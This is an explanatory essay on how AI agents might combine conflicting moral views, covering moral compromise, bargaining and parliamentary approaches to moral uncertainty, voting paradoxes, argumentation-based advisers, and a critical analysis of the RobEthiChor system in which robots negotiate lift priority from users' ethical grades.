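The agents give the liver to Kemal, although one doctor would have chosen Iris and the other Jonas. If either doctor's principle is correct, the agents have picked the wrong patient.

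Parties who disagree about what is right may still make a sensible choice. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a flooding quarry with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. A rescuer thinks a canary's life is equally likely to matter as much as a giraffe's or only a quarter as much. She can block one shaft with bricks, which saves the animals in it but drowns the others. If she does nothing, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. If she divides the bricks between the shafts, the debris kills every animal.

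| What the rescuer does | Value if all lives count equally | Value if a canary counts a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Blocks the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Nothing | 18 | 9 |
| Divides the bricks | 0 | 0 |

The paper's table gives 16 and 8 for doing nothing, which doesn't fit the number of survivors, but the lesson is the same. The rescuer knows that doing nothing is not the best option, because on each view some other option is better. But it achieves 90% of the best result on either view, while blocking a shaft could achieve only half. Dividing the bricks is also a kind of compromise, but it ranks last on both views. Choosing Kemal is more like doing nothing in the quarry, since both doctors rank him second.

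### Reasons to compromise

Martin Benjamin's *Splitting the Difference* (1990) says that moral compromise makes sense when the facts are uncertain, the moral question is complex, resources are scarce, the decision can't wait, and the parties have to go on working together. The doctors face all of these conditions. He argues that people who compromise in such conditions can keep their integrity, because living peacefully with those who disagree may be one of their own values.

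In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), Avishai Margalit calls an agreement *rotten* if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, meaning one of cruelty and humiliation. He thinks nobody should make such an agreement, whatever they gain by it. Designers could easily add this limit to an agent's rules, but it would exclude very few agreements. It would still allow the agreement to fly a drone low over the village, which is wrong but doesn't establish or maintain an inhuman regime.

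Philosophers disagree about whether moral disagreement is itself a reason to compromise. In *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, May (2005) argues that only pragmatic reasons can justify moral compromise in politics. On this view, a supporter of abortion rights may accept some restrictions to avoid losing everything, but others' disagreement gives her no further reason to accept them. Weinstock (2013), in *On the possibility of principled moral compromise*, replies that compromise can show respect for people whose judgment is as good as one's own, and can acknowledge the limits of one's moral reasoning. *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise* defends a similar conclusion.

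Andersen (2019) argues in *What does morality require when we disagree?* that people have a principled reason to accept democratic decisions they disagree with. He argues that this is possible only if disagreement can change which political position is right all things considered, and that if it can, it can also provide a principled reason to compromise. But he groups compromise with voting, delegating to experts and tossing a coin, so his argument seems to support accepting some fair procedure, but not to show that the doctors should meet halfway.

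The doctors' agreement is evidence that Kemal was the right choice only if each doctor took the other's judgment seriously. We can't tell from the log of offers whether they did, because agents following a concession formula would produce the same log either way.

A compromise can also conceal what people think. If the hospital stores only the half-and-half formula, a later reviewer may mistake it for the doctors' considered view, although neither of them believes in it. In *The Epistemic Costs of Compromise in Bioethics*, Devolder and Douglas ask whether there is a principled basis for the disdain bioethicists often face for defending compromise positions.

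### Whether to trust oneself less

Weinstock's appeal to other people's judgment raises the question of how to respond when an *epistemic peer*, someone as likely as oneself to get a question right, disagrees. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and another, equally good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Adam Elga defends a similar position, the *equal weight view*, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007).

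One objection is that it seems odd for a friend who did the sum correctly to give up her answer. Christensen replies that she can't dismiss her friend's answer by relying on the calculation in dispute. She needs an independent reason to think he made the mistake, such as that he has had more to drink.

If the doctors are peers and each is 80% confident in their own principle, both should move to about 50%. But Elga doubts that opponents on an issue like abortion usually count each other as peers. They tend to disagree about many related questions too, so each already has grounds for thinking the other unreliable on the subject. It is less clear whether this is a good excuse, since it lets people discount exactly those who disagree with them most. There is also no independent way to check who has been right about moral questions in the past.

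Even when peers should both become less confident, it doesn't follow that they should adopt a policy halfway between their views. The diners have no reason to believe that each person owes $44, a figure neither of them calculated.

Disagreement may sometimes favour one option over the other. *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* (2021) explores cases where people know more about the moral status of one alternative than of the other, and applies the idea to vegetarianism, abortion and charitable giving. For example, many thoughtful people believe that eating meat is wrong, but few believe that eating vegetables is. The drone agreement is similar, because some people would object morally to the low route and hardly anyone would object to the longer one. Negotiating agents could look for an option that few people would object to morally before they start trading concessions. The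 doctors have no such option, since each thinks that the other's choice would wrong a patient.

### A trade that gets both issues wrong

Parties who disagree about several issues can trade concessions instead of meeting halfway on each issue. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes Victoria, a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Paul becomes a vegetarian on condition that Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each considers what the other does much more valuable than their own small sacrifice. Ord calls such an exchange a *moral trade* because a difference in moral views makes it possible.

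Moral trade can work even when people are on opposite sides. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give both to Oxfam instead. They should still agree if each believes that their own side uses money twice as well as the other. The two campaign donations together would be worth as much to each of them as $500 for their own side, so $2,000 for Oxfam is better if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own side.

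For most of the essay, Ord judges trades by the parties' own moral views. He sets aside whether a trade might be bad according to the correct moral view, or bad for outsiders. The following case shows why those questions matter.

Two hospitals, Mercy and Riverside, are merging, and their agents must agree on common rules. Mercy's managers think staff should hide a terminal diagnosis from a patient if the family asks them to. Riverside's managers think emergency staff should check that patients can pay before treating them. Each hospital rejects the other's view. Suppose both views are wrong, and staff ought to tell patients the truth and treat emergencies before checking that patients can pay. For each hospital, getting its way is worth 3 on the issue it is wrong about and 1 on the other.

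| Terminal diagnosis | Emergencies | Value to Mercy | Value to Riverside | Issues decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide it on request | Check payment first | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Hide it on request | Treat first | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Tell the patient | Check payment first | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Tell the patient | Treat first | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the hospitals tossed a coin for each issue, each could expect ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. They do better by trading, since each then gets its way on the issue it cares about most and ends up with 3. But under that trade, the merged hospital will deceive dying patients and delay treatment for poor ones.

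The correct package is the only inefficient one of the four, because the trade gives both hospitals more. If coin tosses are the fallback, the trade is also the only package both hospitals would accept. The four bargaining rules that gave different results for the generator therefore all lead to the trade.

A moral realist would say that the agents reached the wrong decision on both issues, and that the scores of 3 measure only how well the outcome fits the managers' beliefs. Whether trading usually leads to error depends on how often each party is right about the issue it cares about most. Suppose exactly one side is right on each issue, and each party has a probability q of being right on the issue it cares about most. Trading then gets 2q issues right on average, while coin tosses get 1. Trading is better if q is above ½, which may be true if people know most about what they care about.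 But people also tend to care about issues where they have something to gain, as Riverside does from prompt payment, and this could push q below ½.

For a constructivist who uses Scanlon's test, saying that the managers are wrong "in fact" means that someone could reasonably reject the principles behind their rules. A dying patient could reject a principle that lets relatives decide what she learns about her own body, and a patient with a burst appendix could reject having to prove that he can pay. This constructivist would therefore also condemn the trade, since the patients had no part in it. The hospitals' agreement could settle what is right only on questions where everyone affected could accept any result, such as how to honour retiring staff.

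### Bargaining between moral theories

Once the hospitals merge, their software will have to act on more than one moral view. Philosophers have studied a similar problem, in which one person is unsure which moral theory is true. The most popular answer is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. The person scores each option by how strongly each theory supports it, weights the scores by their confidence in each theory, and chooses the option with the highest average.

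This method requires a single scale for theories that may have nothing in common. It also lets an unlikely theory dominate the decision if the stakes would be enormous under that theory. Someone who is almost sure that insects feel nothing might still have to devote her life to them, because about ten billion billion insects are alive at any time.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as parties to a negotiation instead. For two theories, the method has four steps:

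1. Decide how confident one is in each theory. Let p be the confidence in the first, and 1 − p in the second.
2. Score every option by each theory, with each theory on its own scale. Call an option's scores u₁ and u₂.
3. Choose a disagreement point, with scores d₁ and d₂.
4. Pick the option for which (u₁ − d₁)ᵖ × (u₂ − d₂)¹⁻ᵖ is largest.

This is the weighted Nash rule with confidence in place of bargaining power, and it needs no common scale. Splitting a theory into two copies, each with half the confidence, doesn't change the result, because the exponents add up to the same total. If the rule were adapted for principals, nobody could gain by dividing a fixed share of the weight between two agents.

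In one of their examples, Jenny faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to prevent human extinction or to help homeless people. She is equally confident in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours preventing extinction. Common-sense morality strongly opposes killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. Each pair below gives the utilitarian score first.

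| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| **Prevent extinction** | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| **Help the homeless** | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

Under the method, Jenny should toss a fair coin for each choice if she treats them separately. If she treats them as one choice and sets the disagreement point at (−10, −10), she should let the two die and give the money to prevent extinction. Each theory then gains 19, compared with an expected 10 from the coin tosses.

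The combined answer is attractive, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the difference is a serious problem. Nobody can consider every decision in their life at once, and there is no obviously correct way to group decisions. Agents could therefore reach different moral conclusions depending on how a programmer grouped them.

The right disagreement point is also unclear, because theories can't walk away from a negotiation. It could be the worst outcome for each theory, the result of following a theory chosen at random, or doing nothing. Suppose Jenny has two options and is equally confident in two theories. Each theory's favourite scores 1 by that theory, and the other option scores 0. If disagreement scores 0 for both theories, the method recommends a fair coin toss. If it scores −1 for the second theory and still 0 for the first, the method recommends the first theory's favourite with certainty.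 The second theory loses because failing to agree would be worse by its standards, much as Luke gets fewer quiet evenings because he minds the noise more.

The method also has peculiar implications for compromise. Suppose James is unsure whether to give his money to poor people or to animals, and believes that each extra dollar does as much good as the last. If the disagreement point is the worst outcome for each theory, the method recommends dividing the money in proportion to his confidence in each cause. But tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to the winner scores just as well. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be equally happy with the coin.

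In 2019 they tentatively concluded that at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining, but in the published article of the same title they leave the question open. Kaczmarek and colleagues are more favourable to bargaining. They develop a version that fits the intuition that the more confidence a donor has in a moral theory, the more she should give to the causes it favours. They use bargaining partly because dividing the money can be futile. If Jane gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the effects cancel out, although both theories she finds plausible agree that malaria nets would have been better than nothing.

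These authors all ask what a person should do given her uncertainty. They accept that the true moral theory, if there is one, may require something else. So an agent that applied the weighted rule perfectly would have reached the decision appropriate to someone with those beliefs. If Jenny had thought Mercy's view and Riverside's equally likely to be right, the rule would have recommended the trade.

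Using the method for several principals also requires someone to justify how much weight each principal gets. Being 30% confident in a theory means thinking it has a 30% chance of being true, but a principal's weight doesn't measure how likely the principal is to be right. The weight has to be justified on other grounds, such as equal respect or the number of people the principal represents.

### A parliament of theories

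Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining that moral theories send delegates to a parliament, though he offered this as an inexact metaphor. Newberry and Ord (2021) make the idea more definite in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate, and may trade votes or propose new options. Each then casts one vote, believing that the decision will be made by a lottery in which an option with 20% of the votes has a 20% chance of winning.

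The lottery gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small groups, since every vote for an option it dislikes makes that option more likely to win. But an actual lottery would occasionally pick something that almost everyone opposes. Newberry and Ord therefore stipulate that the option with the most votes wins and that the delegates don't know this.

Their main example is Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She is 40% confident that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters but that of clams doesn't, 10% that the welfare of all animals matters, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. Of the 100 delegates in her parliament, 40 represent views that permit the pork pie, 50 represent views that permit the linguine with clams, and only 30 represent views that permit the lentil curry. Newberry and Ord nevertheless think the parliament would probably choose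 the curry, because most delegates strongly oppose the pie and a few strongly oppose the clams, but none strongly oppose the curry.

That seems a reasonable dinner, but Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the example doesn't contain enough information for a formal verdict. The result depends on how one imagines the delegates bargaining. Imagining this may still help a person reflect on her own values, but an engineer building the parliament would have to specify the delegates' strategies, and different strategies could produce different dinners.

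Hiding the voting rule would also be a problem with real agents. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception. If one hospital's agent held 51% of the votes and knew that the largest share wins, it would have no reason to concede anything. Keeping the agents ignorant would mean misleading the people they represent about how the decision is made, which is hard to reconcile with fair bargaining.

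Like the bargaining method, the parliament can reach different answers depending on how many decisions it considers at once. If it considers them one at a time, delegates can't concede a minor issue to win a major one, so it may choose a series of actions that every theory ranks below another available series. If it considers a whole lifetime of decisions together, nobody can work out what it would do. Newberry and Ord suggest that fully specifying a satisfactory parliament may be about as hard as identifying the ideal form of government.

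### Voting on verdicts and on reasons

More simply, the agents could vote without making deals. Someone could defend the result as fair because every party had an equal say, or as likely to be correct because majorities can be more reliable than individuals. For example, if three agents each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 78% of the time.

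Majority voting can fail to identify a best option when there are more than two. Newberry and Ord give the classic example, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. One third of the delegates prefer A to B and B to C, another third prefer B to C and C to A, and the rest prefer C to A and A to B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the delegates vote on two options and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

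Another difficulty appears when agents vote on their reasons as well as on the verdict. Suppose the villagers now have their own agent, and all three agents agree that the drone may take the low route if and only if its images will help protect wildlife and the loss of privacy will be small.

| Agent | Will the images help? | Will the loss of privacy be small? | Allow the low route? |
|---|---|---|---|
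| Research institute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conservation agency | No | Yes | No |
| Villagers | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each agent is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition while a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. The group could vote on the conditions and derive the verdict from them, which would allow the flight even though two of the three agents oppose it. It could instead vote on the verdict alone and forbid the flight, but then it couldn't justify the decision to the institute, because a majority agrees with the institute on every condition.

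Neither way of voting is always more likely to produce the correct verdict. Suppose each agent has a 70% chance of being right about each condition, and all their errors are independent. If both conditions are met, voting on the conditions gives the correct verdict 61% of the time and voting on the verdict 49%. If neither condition is met, the figures are 95% and 98%. Voting on the verdict is slightly safer when the flight would be wrong, but it blocks more flights that would have been fine.

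A better voting rule can't remove the problem entirely. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views, treats all individuals alike, and decides each question by the same rule, using only the individual answers to that question. Designers have to give up one of these properties, and which one they choose can change the decision about whether the drone flies.

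### An adviser that weighs arguments

In *formal argumentation*, a program represents reasons as arguments, records the conflicts between them, and works out which arguments can be accepted together. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) presents a design for a moral adviser for machines, called Jiminy, that uses this technique. Each stakeholder has an *avatar*, a program that presents arguments based on the stakeholder's norms.

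In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. The avatars and the home's sensors provide five arguments:

- The family's norms say to tell the parents and leave out the police.
- The law says to tell the police.
- The manufacturer's norms say not to report customers unless the law requires it.
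- The teenager says that smoking for medical reasons doesn't count as illegal.
- The sensors indicate that the smoking is recreational.

Jiminy looks for the largest sets of arguments that contain no internal conflict and counter every attack from outside. The sensor evidence defeats the teenager's argument. That leaves two possible sets, both of which include the sensor evidence. One also contains the argument from the law, and the other contains the arguments of the parents and the manufacturer.

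Jiminy chooses between them by comparing the values that the arguments serve. Liao and colleagues assume a ranking with legality at the top, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers and finally health. Under the democratic principle, one set of values is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it has one that is at least as important. The law's side has legality, and the other side has no value as important, so the home calls the police. If responsibility ranked above legality, the home would not call them. Liao and colleagues also describe an elitist principle, under which the two sets tie because each includes health, the lowest-ranked value.

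According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), Jiminy now uses up to three steps. It first examines how the stakeholders' arguments relate to one another, which may be enough to resolve the dilemma. If it isn't, Jiminy combines the stakeholders' norms to see whether their joint expertise provides an answer. If that also fails, it uses context-dependent rules to decide which stakeholder takes precedence.

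Jiminy treats a decision as correct if the arguments for it survive the debate, so it can explain its decisions and reject arguments that rest on factual mistakes, such as the teenager's medical argument. But when the dispute is about values, someone has to supply the ranking or the rules of precedence. Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to set the ranking for critical systems and say users could set it for less critical ones. They leave open how to choose it in general, and note that a stakeholder who enters norms after seeing everyone else's may have an unfair advantage.

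Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, criticise Jiminy for using only values that apply to the situation at hand rather than the stakeholders' whole moral views. They expect this approach to work in situations that designers have prepared for, but to scale badly because each new situation needs more stored values.

### Objections that don't add up

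In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (August 2026), Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme applied formal argumentation to Scanlon's test. Their program simulates a negotiation among everyone the act would affect, which they call *virtual bargaining*, so the people themselves need not take part.

The program gives each person a weight for each value the act would promote or violate, and discards weights below a threshold. It then builds arguments for and against the act. Each argument rests on one person's reason, and fixed rules determine which reasons a person may raise. For example, I can't object to an act because it would physically harm you. The program compares arguments in pairs, one from each side, and never adds weights together.

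In their example, a home robot knows that one partner has secretly smoked a cigarette and has to decide whether to tell the other. The smoker's privacy objection has a weight of 3. The other partner's claim to the information, which would help them make their own choices, has a weight of 2. Both reach the threshold of 2, and the robot keeps the secret because the privacy objection has the greater weight.

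Suppose nine friends also want to know, each with a claim of 2. Adding the claims together would give 20 in favour of telling and 3 against. Under the contractualist framework the smoker still wins, because no other person's claim is as strong. The same rule could protect the villagers from the drone even if thousands of people each enjoyed slightly better wildlife pictures.

Ignoring how many people object is less appealing when the objections are equal or nearly equal. One person's objection of 3 defeats a million objections of 2.9. If one person on one side and a thousand on the other each have an objection of 3, the arguments block each other and the framework gives no verdict, although many people would say the thousand should prevail.

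The weights also raise the familiar problem of comparing how much different people have at stake. Someone has to make that comparison to say that the smoker's 3 outweighs the partner's 2. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect system designers to assign the weights, or software to infer them. They acknowledge that agents could manipulate the result if they set their own weights, and that the link between an argument's weight and Scanlon's idea of reasonable rejection remains informal. The framework also gives a single verdict on one act at a time, whereas Scanlon's test concerns principles for everyone's conduct. A robot may be right to keep one cigarette secret, but deciding whether to keep a thousand cigarettes secret would require a different assessment.

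### The two hospitals again

These methods can give different results for Mercy and Riverside. In the table, the two hospitals have equal weight and the scores are the same as before.

| Method | What it treats as correct | Result for the merged hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | The option with the highest average score across the moral views | The trade, wrong on both issues |
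| Bargaining between theories | The option with the largest weighted product of gains | The trade |
| Moral parliament | The option that wins after the delegates negotiate | Probably the trade |
| Voting on each issue | What most parties favour | A tie on both issues |
| Jiminy | The decision whose arguments survive, if necessary after ranking values or stakeholders | Depends on the ranking |
| Contractualist framework | The side with the strongest individual reason | Right on both issues, if the patients' objections weigh most |

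The contractualist framework has a good chance of reaching the correct rules because it includes the patients, not because it combines the managers' opinions more cleverly. The other methods could include them too. If the patients had an agent with enough votes in the parliament, for instance, the hospitals would need its support. But including the patients doesn't guarantee the correct rules. If a designer gives a family's wish to protect a dying relative a weight of 4 and the patient's wish to know the truth a weight of 3, the contractualist framework will recommend hiding the diagnosis.

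## A worked case: robots that negotiate over who goes first

Most methods for combining moral views exist only on paper or in small demonstrations, but a group of software engineers at two research institutions in central Italy has implemented a negotiation over ethical preferences on real robots. Their system is simple enough to follow from the users' preferences to the final decision.

Memon, Scoccia and colleagues proposed the idea in the 2023 short paper *Don't You Agree with My Ethics? Let's Negotiate!* In their example, two driverless cars, each carrying a passenger with an emergency, arrive at a hospital car park and compete for the nearest space. Each car holds its passenger's ethical principles, ranked by importance. The cars have to obey traffic law, and they negotiate over what the law leaves open. If they can't find an offer that satisfies both passengers' principles, the car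 park's general rules determine who gets the space.

A car should accept the offer that best protects its passenger's important principles, out of those the other car would also accept. Which offer that is depends on how the car compares violations. Suppose a passenger ranks three principles by importance, and offer A violates only the top one while offer B violates the other two. A car programmed to put the most important principle first would accept B, while one programmed to violate as few principles as possible would accept A. Memon and colleagues, who hadn't built anything at that stage, mentioned both tactics and left the choice open.

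### Grades, conditions and offers

*RobEthiChor* (2026), by Memon, Filippone and colleagues, describes the working system of the same name. In its example, robots at an airport take passengers to their gates in wheelchairs. The lift has room for one wheelchair and its robot. Alice, an athlete with an injured leg, and Bob, an elderly man who is late for his flight, both need the lift.

Each passenger uses a phone app to tell the robot their *dispositions* and *status conditions*. Dispositions record how willing the passenger is to give way to certain people, graded from 1 to 5 in the tests. The grades can vary from place to place, as Alice's do. Status conditions are true-or-false facts about the passenger, such as being injured or elderly.

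| Give precedence to | Alice's grade in the airport | Alice's grade in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly people | 2 | 2 |
| Injured people | 3 | 4 |
| People in an emergency | 5 | 5 |
| People travelling with a pet | 2 | Not applicable |
| People with serious medical conditions | Not applicable | 3 |

The robots start to negotiate only when they detect that both need the same thing at the same time. They then follow these steps:

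1. One robot asks for its passenger to go first and discloses one of the passenger's conditions.
2. The other robot scores the request with its own passenger's grades. It adds up the grades for the conditions it has just learned about, and subtracts the grades for all of its own passenger's conditions.
3. If the result is above zero, it accepts, and the first passenger takes the lift.
4. If the result is zero or less, it refuses and makes a request of its own, disclosing one of its passenger's conditions. Each later request adds one more condition, starting with those linked to the highest grades.
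5. A robot that has disclosed everything sends an empty offer and keeps listening. If the other robot has nothing left to disclose either, they quit without an agreement.

Written as a formula, the score in step 2 is

U = I(disclosed conditions of the other passenger) − I(all conditions of one's own passenger)

where I is the sum of the grades that the receiving robot's passenger gives to those conditions. (A grade can also count negatively, if giving someone the lift would go against a disposition.) When the robots quit, a default rule decides, for example that whoever came first goes first.

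The robots disclose conditions one at a time to reveal as little as possible about their passengers, and they never exchange grades. Passengers can also keep a condition out of the negotiation. Afterwards, the robots delete what they have learned.

This differs from most automated bargaining. There are only two possible outcomes, Alice first or Bob first, and a new offer changes only the reasons given for one of them. The robots don't lower their demands as time passes, and they ignore what they would get without an agreement. If Alice arrived first, her robot could secure the lift for her by refusing every offer, but it will still give way if Bob's claim scores higher by her grades. Its acceptance means that Bob has the stronger claim by the standards Alice entered, so it has more moral content than an acceptance in a price negotiation.

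### Alice and Bob at the lift

Bob's robot begins by disclosing that he is elderly. In the table, Alice grades his age at 2 and her own injury at 3, so the score is 2 − 3 = −1. Her robot refuses and discloses the injury. Bob's robot also refuses, because his flight is about to board and the gate has changed, and it now discloses this emergency too. Alice's grades for Bob's age and emergency add up to 2 + 5 = 7, well above the 3 for her injury, so her robot lets him go first.

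Memon and colleagues calculate the first score differently, as 2 − 4 = −2. Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025) printed the same table in the preprint, and the journal version still doesn't explain the 4. It may be Alice's grade for injury, but she grades injury at 4 only in the hospital. Or the 4 may include a fear of flying, which Memon and colleagues attribute to Alice in the calculation but don't grade in the table. If she graded it 1, the total would be right, but a few paragraphs earlier they put her whole claim at 3.

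Bob gets the lift either way. In a closer case, one point could decide who gets it. By Alice's grades, an elderly passenger with a dog has a claim worth 2 + 2 = 4. That passenger would go ahead of Alice if Alice's claim were worth 3, but not if it were worth 4.

When grades are added together, two lesser claims can outweigh a greater one, as the passenger with the dog also shows. Alice thinks injury matters more than old age and more than travelling with a pet, but her robot could still send her to the back because someone else is both old and travelling with a pet. She may find this reasonable, or she may have meant that injured people should always go before people with dogs, and the grades can't show which.

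In the hospital version, Alice's and Bob's robots meet in a narrow corridor. Bob's grades there favour injured people, so his robot lets Alice through. Memon and colleagues call such agreements *situational* because the same two people may reach a different agreement elsewhere, even if neither has changed their ethical views.

### What the tests measured

Memon and colleagues tested the system on two small wheeled robots. They invented ten passengers and wrote a profile for each from a list of 17 dispositions and 27 conditions. Each of the 45 possible pairs negotiated four times in an airport setting and four times in a hospital setting.

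| | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 180 | 180 |
| Runs that ended in agreement | 140 (77.8%) | 132 (73.3%) |
| Runs that ended without agreement | 40 (22.2%) | 48 (26.7%) |
| Match with the expected outcomes | All | All |

A pair always got the same result when it repeated a negotiation in the same setting, whichever robot started. The 180 runs therefore amount to 45 different cases, 35 of which ended in agreement in the airport and 33 in the hospital. The result differed between the two settings for 16 pairs.

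The Alice and Bob in these tests have different profiles from the pair in the worked example. In the airport, neither is willing to give way and they reach no agreement. In the hospital, Alice goes first.

The negotiations took 0.67 seconds on average, fast enough for a lift. In stress tests with much larger profiles, the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. With 100 dispositions and 100 conditions that all applied, the robots needed 11.5 seconds on average. Disclosing several conditions at once would speed up the negotiations but reveal more about the passengers.

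One of the researchers worked out the expected outcomes by hand from the same profiles and conditions that the robots used, and a second researcher checked them independently. The robots' complete agreement with these outcomes therefore shows that the software used the grades as intended. That was worth checking, since programs often contain mistakes, and a robot that ignored its user's preferences would be no use. But the agreement doesn't show that the grades were any good, so it doesn't show that the robots decide correctly.

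Suppose the researchers had given all ten passengers a disposition to let celebrities go first, with a grade of 5, and had graded every medical condition 1. They could have worked out the expected outcomes in the same way, and the robots would have matched them again, even though injured people would have had to wait for celebrities. The test measures how faithfully the robots follow the passengers' profiles, so it would give the same reassuring result whether those profiles were good or bad.

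It also measures only part of fidelity, because the passengers are fictional and nobody could check whether a robot had understood them. In Anthropic's book-swapping experiment, researchers could compare what an agent believed about its principal with the principal's own ranking. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no profiles from real users, and they plan experiments to test whether people accept the robots' decisions. They add that the grades they chose may be biased, and that a scale from 1 to 5 may have reduced the number of agreements because it leaves little room for differences.

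The agreement rate depends on which passengers were invented, so it doesn't measure moral success either. If all the passengers had been willing to give way to anyone, the robots would have agreed every time.

Memon and colleagues write that neither their system nor the related ones can ensure that a machine will always behave ethically by some commonly accepted ideal. They think it is technically possible to encode moral values as dispositions, but don't presume that psychologists, philosophers and social scientists will all accept their way of doing it. They describe the outcomes as aligned with the ethical preferences of everyone involved, which is a weaker claim, but the rule doesn't always produce such outcomes.

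### Three cases derived from the rule

The cases below follow from the published definitions, but Memon and colleagues do not report them as results. Alice is injured and Bob is elderly, and nothing else about them matters.

| Derived case | Alice's grades | Bob's grades | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each favours the other | Injury 1, age 5 | Injury 5, age 1 | Whoever makes the first offer |
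| Each favours their own condition | Injury 5, age 1 | Injury 1, age 5 | Whoever the default rule favours |
| Both favour the injured | Injury 5, age 1 | Injury 5, age 1 | Alice |

When each favours the other, both think the other should go first. If Alice's robot makes the first offer, Bob's robot calculates 5 − 1 = 4 and accepts. If Bob's robot offers first, Alice's robot does the same calculation and Bob gets the lift. People get into the same situation when each holds a door open for the other, and it usually doesn't matter how they resolve it.

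But the robots record an agreement that goes against the winner's own ethics. According to Alice's grades, Bob should have gone first, but her robot won her the lift because a robot never checks its own request against its user's grades. Her robot couldn't have checked at that point anyway, since Bob's robot hadn't disclosed his age. The robots could avoid this by disclosing both passengers' conditions before either accepted, but the passengers would lose some of the privacy that gradual disclosure protects. None of the 45 pairs tested had this problem, because the result for every pair was the same whichever robot started.

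When each favours their own condition, both robots calculate 1 − 5 = −4, and they quit once they have nothing more to disclose. The default rule then determines who goes first. In the tests, it would have settled 10 pairs in the airport and 12 in the hospital, roughly a quarter of all cases, so it strongly affects how the system treats people.

Memon and colleagues present the default as part of hard ethics, the rules that the robots must follow. But no law gives priority to the first wheelchair to reach a lift. An airport could instead give it to the passenger whose flight leaves sooner, or toss a coin. First come, first served also ignores everything the passengers have told their robots about their health. It may still be a good default, because people understand it and can see whether the robots have followed it. But the airport has to defend it as its own moral choice.

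When both favour the injured, Alice always wins and both sets of grades support the result. This is about as much as one could ask of an agreement over a lift, but Bob can see that he would do better by lying.

If Bob falsely reports an injury, his claim is worth 5 + 1 = 6 by both sets of grades. His robot now refuses Alice's request, since 5 − 6 = −1. It first discloses only the false injury, which fails because it ties with Alice's real one at 5 − 5 = 0. Then it adds his age, Alice's robot calculates 6 − 5 = 1, and Bob goes first. The false report makes Bob always win, when he would otherwise always lose.

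He could also misstate his values. If Bob tells the app that he grades age 5 and injury 1, his robot will refuse to give way and the default rule will decide, so he will get the lift whenever he arrived first. A robot can check some facts, for example by scanning a boarding pass to confirm that a flight is about to leave. It is much harder to check whether someone really believes that old people should go before injured people. Since the grades are private, Alice wouldn't know that Bob had entered unusual ones.

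This weakness is serious if the robots' users are strangers who want to catch their flights. It would matter less in a hospital where staff enter the conditions from medical records, or among neighbours who would be embarrassed to be caught lying.

### Whether the method is utilitarian

Memon and colleagues say that their utility function is in line with utilitarian ethics, which they describe as seeking the greatest good for the greatest number. But a utilitarian adds up how well things go for different people, while Alice's robot totals the grades for Bob's conditions and for Alice's separately, then compares the two totals. It uses only Alice's grades, and neither robot combines what is good for Alice with what is good for Bob.

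The grades also measure the wrong thing for a utilitarian. Alice's 3 for injured people measures how much priority she thinks they deserve, not how much they would suffer by waiting. A sprained ankle counts the same as a broken hip. A utilitarian would want to know how long the lift takes, how likely Bob is to miss his flight, and who else is waiting behind them. Memon and colleagues explicitly leave out third parties.

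One could try to make the method more utilitarian by adding both users' grades. Suppose Alice grades age 3 and injury 2, while Bob grades age 1 and injury 5. The totals are 4 for age and 7 for injury, so Alice should go first. Under the actual rule, if Bob's robot makes the first offer, Alice's robot calculates 3 − 2 = 1 and lets Bob go first. The negotiated result depends on who makes the first offer, whereas the combined grades favour Alice either way.

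Adding the grades would also require comparing Bob's scale with Alice's, which RobEthiChor avoids. If Bob multiplied all his grades by ten, no decision would change, because his robot only checks whether a score is above zero. In this respect the method resembles the Nash rule more than the utilitarian one.

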